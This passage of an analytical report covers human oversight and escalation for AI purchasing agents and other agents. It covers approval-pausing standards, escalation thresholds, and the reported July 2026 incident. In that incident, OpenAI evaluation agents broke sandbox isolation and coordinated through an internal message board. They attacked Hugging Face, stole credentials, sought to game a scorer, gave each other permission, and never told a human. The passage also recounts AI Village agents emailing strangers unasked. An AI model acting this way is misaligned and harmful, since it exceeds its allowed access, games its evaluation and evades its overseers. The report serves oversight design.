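AWS's advice on format is sensible but comes without test results. The studies described earlier of people reading long agent records or exact file changes are only indirect evidence, because they don't show which layout of a request works best.

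The manufacturer could find out with planted orders. If supervisors catch 40% of the planted errors with one format and 60% with another, the manufacturer would need about 95 planted orders per format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five a day in total, the test would last about 38 working days.

### Pausing and resuming in current software

Most of this requires software that can pause an agent, save its progress and resume it after someone answers. Agent-building frameworks now offer this as a standard feature. In Agno's *User Confirmation*, for example, a developer marks a tool as needing confirmation. The agent pauses before each use of that tool and continues when the developer's program passes on a decision.

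The Agent2Agent standard has the two paused states described earlier, for missing input and missing authorisation. According to Ghumare, the agent that sent the task can learn of a pause by checking repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or registering a web address to which the other agent sends updates. The registered address suits a supervisor who may take hours to respond, because no connection has to stay open. The same update may arrive twice, so the software should avoid paging the supervisor twice.

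*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, describes how a request for authorisation can pass through several agents before it reaches a person. If the agent that sent the task is working for another agent, it can also pause its own task and pass the request up. Each agent in the chain can do the same until the request reaches a person.

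The standard, whose version 1.0.1 appeared in May 2026, doesn't define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. It forbids agents to assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task, unless something outside the standard provides for that. The manufacturer should therefore record the order, maximum amount and expiry time with each approval. AGNTCY has outlined an approval tied to a single task but doesn't issue one yet.

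The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, changed how tools ask users for information in its version of 28 July 2026. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the new method. A tool that needs more information ends the current request with a result marked "input required". The agent's software asks the user, then sends the request again with the answer and a saved record of the tool's progress. The tool must not assume that an answer will come. If nobody replies, the request stays unfinished, so the developer has to add a reminder and a default.

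The saved note should expire after a short time so that nobody can reuse it later. A supervisor who answers a purchasing request the next morning may therefore have to answer a new copy, which is a nuisance but useful if the price has changed overnight.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lists three possible responses to a request: accept, decline and cancel. Cancel means that the user closed the request without choosing, or that the page failed to load. Software that treats a cancelled request as a refusal might drop a good offer because a supervisor's browser crashed. It should ask again or use the default for when nobody answers.

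MCP can present a request as a form or as a web link. Forms shouldn't contain clickable links, which protects users from malicious links but also makes it harder to link to original records. The manufacturer's own approval screen can show those records beside the form. If the request uses a web link instead, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so a careless developer could record that click as approval of a three-year contract.

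AWS describes two levels of approval in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. "User confirmation" pauses the agent before it calls a chosen function and gives the application the function's name and values, so the application can ask the user to approve or reject the call. "Return of control" gives the application the whole function call, which it can check, change, refuse or show to a person. Return of control applies to every action in a group, whereas a developer can set user confirmation for a single function.

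With return of control, the manufacturer's ordering software could check a contract's length first and involve a supervisor only if the contract runs over a year. With user confirmation, the user would have to confirm every contract. In both cases, the application has to provide the time limit and the second reviewer. AWS recommends these features mainly where the user is also the approver. When the reviewer is someone else, it suggests Step Functions, a workflow service that can pause a job and send it to another person if nobody answers in time.

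### Supervising agents as a first tier

The purchasing agents could report to a more capable agent that resolves what it can and passes the rest to a person. AWS recommends that an agent turn to another agent when a task needs abilities it lacks, and to a person when confidence is low, the stakes are high or repeated attempts have failed. Using one trigger for both would send people too many routine tasks or leave agents to decide too many serious ones.

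Shaikh's model of self-escalation, in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, shows why the triggers differ. A junior agent keeps a running estimate of its chance of success and can hand the task to a senior agent at any point. Let *b* be that estimate, *q* the chance that the senior agent gets the task right, *g* the cost of handing over and *W* the cost of a wrong result. When the junior agent has finished its work and only has to decide whether to submit it, it should hand over if

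*b* < *q* − *g*/*W*.

Suppose the senior agent is right 95% of the time and costs $4 per order, and a wrong order costs $400. A junior agent should then hand over an order only if it is less than 94% sure. If it is 96% sure, its expected loss is $16 if it keeps the order and $24 if it hands it over. A review by a supervisor who catches every error would cost only $10, but an agent that follows only the rule for senior agents would never ask for one.

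Earlier in the task, the junior agent can also wait for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the best policy handed over before the last step only if the estimate fell below a threshold of 2% to 8%. At the last step, the threshold rose to 75%. Waiting carried little risk in the simulation because unfinished work did no harm. A purchasing agent sends messages and makes commitments as it works, so it should hand over sooner.

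In the model, escalations can also fall while accuracy gets worse. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes, the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. A supervisor who saw only the drop in escalations might conclude that the agents had improved.

Shaikh tested the idea on 257 programming tasks with two small Qwen models, both far less capable than the models of December 2026. The junior model failed 97 tasks. The senior model solved 54 of those, so even perfect escalation from junior to senior would have left 43 of them (44%) unsolved. More capable models will fail less often, but a senior agent may still fail at some of the same things as a junior agent from the same family.

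### What three layers lose

Like questions, reports can get lost as they pass through layers of agents. If three layers each pass on 90% of serious reports, and their mistakes are independent, about 73% (0.9³) arrive. But the supervisors also see fewer false alarms. The next table starts with the monitor that raises 9 correct alerts and 200 false ones a day, and assumes that each layer passes on 90% of the correct alerts and 30% of the false ones. It also assumes that with no layers, the supervisors recognise 40% of the correct alerts. The last column shows what share of the correct alerts reaching them they would have to recognise to catch as many with layers.

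| Layers | Correct alerts that arrive | False alerts that arrive | Precision | Recognition needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 200 | 4% | 40% |
| One | 8.1 | 60 | 12% | 44% |
| Two | 7.3 | 18 | 29% | 49% |
| Three | 6.6 | 5 | 55% | 55% |

The first layer is clearly worth using. It removes 140 false alarms a day and loses about one correct alert, which supervisors can make up for by being only slightly more attentive. The third layer loses almost as many correct alerts but removes only 13 false ones. Supervisors can already read all 25 alerts a day that remain after two layers, so the third saves them very little time.

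If all three layers run on the same model, they may discard the same reports, in which case up to 90% would reach the supervisors. That is a better average, but the lost reports could be the same kind every time. For example, if the model always dismisses complaints about unusual penalty clauses, the supervisors will never receive those complaints.

A direct route to a person reduces both problems. Suppose there are three layers, and agents also send half of the serious reports and 5% of the false alarms straight to a supervisor, whatever the layers do with them. The share of serious reports that reach a supervisor rises from 73% to 86%. Supervisors then receive about eight correct alerts and 15 false ones a day. Two layers without a direct route would deliver fewer correct alerts and more false ones.

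If agents could send everything directly, the 200 false alarms would come back. The manufacturer could reserve the direct route for suspected misconduct, ongoing irreversible harm, and any complaint about a supervising agent. Software should deliver these reports without the supervising agents' approval, although those agents could add comments. It should also group copies of the same report, so that forty agents with the same complaint don't fill a supervisor's screen.

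The supervisors should also be able to see what the layers discard. With three layers and no direct route, the layers discard about 197 reports a day, of which two or three are serious. A supervisor who reads 20 of them at random each day will find a serious one about every four days. If the same kind of serious report keeps turning up, the manufacturer can add it to the list of reports that go directly to a person.

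## The OpenAI agent incident of July 2026

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Each time, the agents either continued or were running again within days. The unusually detailed published accounts show what people knew and decided, as well as what the agents did.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw in software. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox without internet access and meant the agents to work alone. But they all had access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, and used it as a message board. As Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between July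 8 and 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have, because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

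### The signals and the decisions

The table lists each signal. The last column is a judgement based on the published facts, since OpenAI doesn't classify the failures this way.

| Date | What people knew | Who received it | What they decided | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | No stop on record | Channel |
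| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents with a message board | On-call staff | They advised that the evaluation need not stop | Interpretation, perhaps authority |
| July 4–5 | Artifactory went down, and agents had gained administrator access to it | Incident responders and their leaders | They opened a security incident, fixed the known flaws and rebuilt the service | Channel |
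| July 7 | The known flaws had fixes | Unnamed people at OpenAI | They approved a restart | Authority |
| July 8–13 | Nothing, as far as the reports show | Nobody | None | Trigger |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether the break-in affected its own data | Interpretation |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Security responders | They stopped the evaluation after five and a half hours | Slow response |
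| July 20 | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the evaluation completely | None |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* drew attention to the June 27 alert. OpenAI's report confirms the alert but describes the staff's response slightly differently. Axios writes that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue, while OpenAI writes that they "advised" that it could. Someone who gives advice may not have the authority to decide, and OpenAI doesn't say who did.

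The on-call staff had good reason to pause the test once they found that agents were communicating through a message board, because OpenAI had meant to isolate them and a paused test can resume later with little harm. Still, it is easy to judge the staff too harshly in hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so scanning a network could have looked like part of the job, and nobody knew that the agents would later attack Hugging Face.

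The late-May observation is harder to assess. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board, so the information failed to reach people who needed it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that saw the board reported it to anyone. If the team thought the board was unimportant, the first failure was that the team misinterpreted what it saw.

By early July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory had overloaded it. The responders found an unauthorised administrator account, removed the shared credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the message board. These were reasonable repairs to vulnerable software, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to cooperate. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents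 were writing to a new board by 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later.

The June 27 and July 5 alerts concerned the same evaluation and the same service. Anyone who approved the restart should have had both alerts and an explanation of why the agents had broken into Artifactory. Someone who saw only the second alert might naturally have concluded that the repairs had solved the problem.

No alert reached a person at OpenAI during the attack. The company already ran monitors that read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

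Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 is the signal most affected by hindsight. A customer hearing about a break-in has no obvious reason to suspect its own agents. Somebody who knew about the message board and the forbidden internet access might have made the connection, but that knowledge had not spread. The delay no longer mattered much to Hugging Face, since the attack was over, but agents were still working their way into OpenAI's own systems.

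The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but they then found one more version in use and shut it down on July 29. A person with the authority to stop agents also needs a complete list of what is running.

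OpenAI's technical report says that the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says that they "should" have. "Should" fits the June 27 alert better, because the responders already knew that the isolation had failed.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

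Some of these tasks may only be very hard. But ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That is more than 22%, perhaps because models solved some of those tasks by an unintended route.

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also joined the board more often. The extra time may not cause misconduct, since an agent with more time also has more chances to come across a message board. Still, both findings suggest a practical trigger for human review. OpenAI had the record of failures before July, so its software could have ended an attempt at a never-solved task after a set amount of effort and listed the task for a person to check.

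Much of the agents' effort also rested on a misunderstanding. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer. Most of the agents that joined the attack on another company at its peak hoped to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

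A person could have cleared this up in a minute. An agent that wants to cheat is unlikely to ask how closely anyone will check. But an agent that reported "this flaw can't produce the answer" would have given OpenAI useful information about a broken task, and could then have stopped.

### Why no agent told a person

Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, or tried to. They found three to six agents that considered it, fewer than one in 200, and none that did it.

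Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The few that thought about telling someone gave up. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way to reach a person. Some turned to the message board instead, including one that asked the other agents for urgent containment after it saw a private key.

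Agents that refused to take part did not report the attack either. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. OpenAI quotes two agents that read about the attack and declined to join, and says some others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that proposed the email obeyed. These agents had some limits, but a person at OpenAI would have learned of those limits only by reading the transcripts.

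Other agents also gave permission in place of a person. One agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

None of the 1,200 agents reported. If they acted independently, each agent's chance of reporting was probably below 0.25%. They probably did not act independently, because most were copies of one model and read the same messages.

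Leading models reliably reported a cheating teammate in tests by Wu and colleagues, but those tests involved different models from the incident, only one bad teammate, and an accountable person to tell. Agents in ExploitGym had no user to tell. A reporting route would have removed one of their reasons for silence, but most of them never looked for one, so their instructions would have had to mention the route and explain when to use it.

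OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising broken tasks and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Both measures address causes of the incident. However, OpenAI's published plan covers alerts from monitors and employees and does not describe a way for an agent in an evaluation to contact a person for clarification.

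A report from an agent might not have stopped the evaluation. On June 27, on-call staff already knew about the message board and advised that the evaluation could continue.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has since connected the monitors that read its models' reasoning to an alert system. It describes four steps:

1. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. This is a goal, not a guarantee.
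2. The gravest alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. That person can end the experiment.
3. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody responds within a short time, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this in August and gave no exact time limit.

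The third step is the most important change because it requires responders to have a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June the evaluation continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders would have had to stop the evaluation after the June 27 alert, since they had confirmed that the activity was real.

Automatic termination is also a sensible default for this kind of work, because stopping an evaluation halfway usually wastes only time and computing power.

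On July 19, the rules would have given staff 30 minutes to be notified and 30 minutes to decide, so responders would have paused the agents by about 13:03, before the 956 secrets were read at 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline. An hour would be too long for an action like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, so such actions still need an approval gate.

The 30-minute rule applies only to alerts classed as grave, so it would not have applied to the June 27 alert if someone had classed that alert as routine. OpenAI is writing severity levels that will cover unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. It also plans to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve a restart, which would help with decisions like the one on July 7.

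False alarms could also weaken the rules. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. If a monitor wrongly raised a grave alert in 0.1% of 20,000 runs, it would page staff 20 times. At 30 minutes each, these alerts would take ten hours to investigate, and staff could soon develop alert fatigue. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for these monitors.

### Whether current monitoring would have caught it

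OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company's timeline makes this plausible. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11.

| Earlier event | Time (UTC) | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | July 8, 00:06 | 77 hours |
| Agents write to the new message board | July 8, 16:01 | 61 hours |
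| An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41 | 19 hours |

The claim therefore holds if the monitor would have reacted to the internet access or the message board, but not if it would have reacted only to the credentials. OpenAI says the monitor would have caught the "initial relevant activity", but doesn't specify which activity that was. Early detection seems likely, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about both the internet access and the message board.

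But this test was easy in one respect, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to detect these kinds of behaviour while investigating the incident. A monitor adjusted with knowledge of an incident should do well on it, so its success is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. A fairer test would use incidents that the people who adjusted the monitor had never seen, and would also count false alarms.

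Even if the page had gone out, someone would still have had to act on it. The claim is about detection, and the June 27 alert shows that detection may not be enough. The page would probably have prevented the breach only if the new rule on pausing had also been in place.

The same monitor may also detect less in newer models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that monitoring Astra, OpenAI's next model, by reading its reasoning is substantially less effective than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

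### The limits of the outside investigation

Three days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure on the company for a full account. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, and it also agreed to let Wijk and colleagues investigate. They spent six days at its offices over three visits and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

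The investigators' evidence on the agents' behaviour is strong. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI then supplied many more. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to an agent in the final collection.

The investigators learned much less about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the agents' behaviour and the test. Six closely follow questions from an earlier post by the investigators, and OpenAI asked them to add the seventh, on whether the test contributed to the misconduct. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. The period did not include the late-May sighting or the events of July 19, and none of the questions covered OpenAI's safeguards, its own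 investigation or its planned remedies. The account of what staff knew and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, as does the claim about current monitoring, which the investigators did not test.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They say that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

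Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read everything themselves and relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, which could have made the behaviour seem more innocent than it was. The finding that almost no agent considered telling a person comes from a search of this kind, which may have missed some cases but is unlikely to have missed many agents that tried to alert a person.

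Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) criticises OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate and points out that the company didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened. This criticism is fair for July 8 to 13, when no alert came, but it doesn't explain the earlier failures, when people did receive the information. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, so the agents can't have thought that an attack on Hugging Face was part of the test. The exact wording would still be useful, because it would show whether the instructions covered what to do with an impossible task.

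Legal proceedings may reveal more. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Neither report identifies who decided to continue on June 27 or who approved the restart on July 7, but those documents could.

OpenAI resumed its work in stages. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* says the company is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the flags depend on reading the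 model's reasoning, some of the drop could also come from misbehaviour the monitor no longer detects.

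## Whom to contact when agents belong to different organisations

During the attack in July 2026, OpenAI could stop its own agents and Hugging Face could shut them out, but neither company could see the whole attack from its own records. The same problem arises when agents of different companies do ordinary business. A purchasing supervisor who notices something wrong may not know who is responsible for the supplier's agent, and can't switch it off.

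### Three levels of shared authority

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules. In open environments, no authority covers both sides.

| Level | Purchasing example | Who can receive an alert | Who can stop the agents |
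|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The manufacturer's 40 purchasing agents | Its own supervisors | Its own supervisors |
| Agreed rules | Purchasing agents and suppliers' agents trade in a marketplace | The supervisors, the supplier's contact and the marketplace operator | Each company can stop its own agents, and the operator may be able to suspend both sides |
| No common authority | A purchasing agent finds an unknown seller online | The manufacturer's supervisors, and perhaps nobody on the other side | The manufacturer can stop its own agent and block the seller |

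At the middle level, who can stop both agents depends largely on who set the rules. A marketplace operator can often suspend both parties. If two companies have only a contract with each other, nobody can stop both agents unless the contract gives someone that power.

A company can also move to another level without noticing. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Those people can spot a strange offer and phone Walmart. If a supplier replaces them with an agent, Walmart loses a contact point that nobody had to design.

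Supervisors can intervene too late even with their own agents. In another of the report's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent committed would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

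### A loop that neither company can see

Suppose the factory uses 100 tonnes of steel a week at $1,000 a tonne, and the supplier normally delivers in four weeks. The purchasing agent orders an extra 100 tonnes whenever the quoted delivery time grows by a week, so that the factory won't run out. The supplier's agent adds a week to its quotes whenever its order book grows by 100 tonnes.

One late shipment can start a loop. The quoted delivery time rises to five weeks, the purchasing agent orders an extra 100 tonnes of steel, the quote rises to six weeks, and so on. After five extra orders, the quote is ten weeks and the manufacturer has committed $500,000 to steel beyond its normal use.

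An approval gate may not help, because the metals supervisor sees a longer delivery time and an order that covers it, which looks prudent. The supplier's supervisor sees rising demand and may add a shift. Neither company knows what is causing the change it sees. A monitor that compares orders with the factory's actual use of steel would be more likely to detect the problem.

That monitor should alert the metals supervisor, who can immediately hold the extra orders and then phone the person responsible for the supplier's agent. Sending the warning from one agent to the other would be risky, because the supplier's agent might treat "we have ordered too much" as an attempt to renegotiate, and a person might never read it.

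A phone call works well here because the loop harms both companies. If the pattern were a surcharge that benefited the supplier, the supplier's supervisor would have less reason to act and might use the warning to hide the evidence. In that case, the manufacturer should first contact the marketplace operator, if there is one. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that because price coordination usually benefits the companies whose agents do it, the shared rules have to make the safeguards compulsory.

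The two supervisors can freely compare the dates and quantities of past orders, since both companies already have them. But to find the cause, each needs information the other has. The factory's stock records would show that the extra orders don't reflect real demand, but they would also help the supplier in the next price negotiation. The supplier's order book contains other customers' confidential orders.

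A narrower answer is often enough. The manufacturer can confirm that its weekly use hasn't changed, and the supplier can confirm that no other customer's orders have grown. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove some such claims without revealing the data behind them. They also suggest that each company sign its own logs. A signature commits the company to what the log contains, though it doesn't prove the log is true. If several suppliers are involved, the manufacturer should talk to each one separately, because rivals who explain their prices to each other on a shared call could end up coordinating them.

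It also matters which side pauses. If only the manufacturer pauses its extra orders and keeps buying its usual 100 tonnes a week, the loop ends, although the 500 extra tonnes remain on order. If only the supplier's agent pauses, the purchasing agent could mistake the lack of replies for a shortage and buy the next four weeks' steel elsewhere. By the time the supplier resumed, the manufacturer would have paid $400,000 for steel it had already ordered. The side that pauses should therefore tell the other side's supervisor how long the pause will last and what will happen to existing orders.

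### Ways to connect the right people

Some of the machinery for this exists, but mostly within a single platform or contract.

| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier tied to an organisation | Technical standards, and identification within some payment systems | A widely trusted body that issues identifiers for agents everywhere |
| Published emergency contact | A standard file for websites' security contacts | A common equivalent for agents |
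| Shared incident channel | Response teams for conventional cybersecurity, and private contracts | Joint response plans and compulsory incident sharing for agents |
| Operator that can suspend both sides | Suspension within one platform | A coordinated halt across platforms |

An agent can already identify itself to a website using Web Bot Auth. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. But Reid and colleagues find that agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that made security certificates nearly universal on websites. Withdrawing an agent's credential is also hard, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of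 almost 90 agents each.

An identifier shows which organisation is responsible, but not whom to call at night. Since 2022, website owners have had a standard file, security.txt, for publishing a security contact and the entry's expiry date. A supplier could publish a similar file for its agents, with a phone number for someone who can pause them. The AI Village agents have built a public page that is superficially similar, but it helps outside agents find and contact them rather than a human.

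Without waiting for a standard, two companies can use their contract to name a contact on each side, set a response time and specify who may pause what. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree on a joint response plan in advance, at least for data leaks.

The advantage of contacting a platform operator is that only one person has to act. If each company's contact independently answers within 15 minutes 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time. An equally reliable operator can suspend both sides 80% of the time. Reid and colleagues also propose that platforms suspend both sides automatically when a monitor detects matching price rises.

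An operator has power only over its own platform. The AI Village removed OpenAI's o3 model after it had spread false information for months, but could not have removed it from other platforms. Reid and colleagues point out that when a failure spreads across several platforms, their operators have no forum in which to coordinate a halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

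### When contact is itself a cost

When an agent contacts a stranger, it places almost no burden on its owner but takes up the stranger's time. On 22 December 2025, the organisers of the AI Village asked its agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week, and to get confirmation that the recipients appreciated them. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, mainly to software developers and educators, and carefully checked that each one had gone out. It mentions only one confirmed positive response.

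One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who reacted furiously in public. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed from the project's logs how an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the record of a code change on GitHub and emailed him on Christmas Day. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." to a similar email.

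AI Digest's account, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to misdate the complaints. It places them at 18:10 on 25 December, but the logs show that the agent did not email van Rossum until about 18:28 UTC that day. The agents probably read the complaints on 26 December, because one agent remarked that the complaints supported a "new policy" that the organisers announced that day.

The new policy banned unsolicited emails, and the organisers soon extended it to comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, thought the emails had wasted little time but conceded that the organisers should probably have acted sooner. They had some warning, because by November Claude agents in the Village had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors, and many went to invented addresses. Willison argues that no agent should email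 strangers without human review, whether or not the emails contain errors.

The organisers later moved closer to that position. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that agents must now request approval before they contact a person, and that the organisers approve only messages that should be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies and messages to AIs outside the Village are exempt. Exempting messages to outside AIs would be unsafe for the purchasing department, since a message to a supplier's agent can commit the manufacturer to a purchase. The rule also relies on the agents to follow it, because, as Willison points out, an agent with an unrestricted computer could open another email account.

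Purchasing agents can also waste people's time. Willison (2026) criticises an experiment in which an agent often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. A published emergency number could attract many such messages. If a supplier has 200 customers whose agents each month raise one false emergency per customer, it will get nine or ten false emergencies every working day.

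The manufacturer's agents should therefore normally alert their own supervisor, who decides whether to call the supplier. A total ban on contacting outsiders would go too far, because it would block even a warning to someone whose systems are under attack. If no supervisor answers an alert about an attack, software could send one prepared message to the other company's published contact and block any repeats.

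### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers that develop high-risk AI systems and on the deployers that use them. A provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. The provider must report the incident to the regulator within 15 days of learning about it, 10 days if someone has died, or two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

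The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will apply the rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

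The start date for incident reporting is less clear. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delays most of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The provider's duty to report incidents is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the delayed sections, so the duty may have little practical effect before December 2027. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is also in the delayed sections.

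An agent that buys steel is probably not high-risk. The high-risk areas listed in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* include critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. But the manufacturer's hiring could be covered. Suppose it uses an agent to assess applicants, and a recruitment agency uses another to choose whom to send. The agency's agent stops sending the kinds of people that the hiring agent rejects, and the hiring agent then ranks them even lower because it rarely sees them. The two agents could eventually exclude almost all older applicants.

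The Act would require each company to have someone who could stop its own system, but it would not require anyone to be able to stop both. Each company would report to its own provider and to the regulator, but would have no specific duty to warn the other company. Each provider might also find it hard to establish that its system had caused the harm, since it would have only half of the records. Even a report made on time could come too late for applicants, because the provider has up to 15 days to make it. The manufacturer and the agency could partly address these problems in their contract by naming the two people who must be told about a problem and letting either of them pause both agents.
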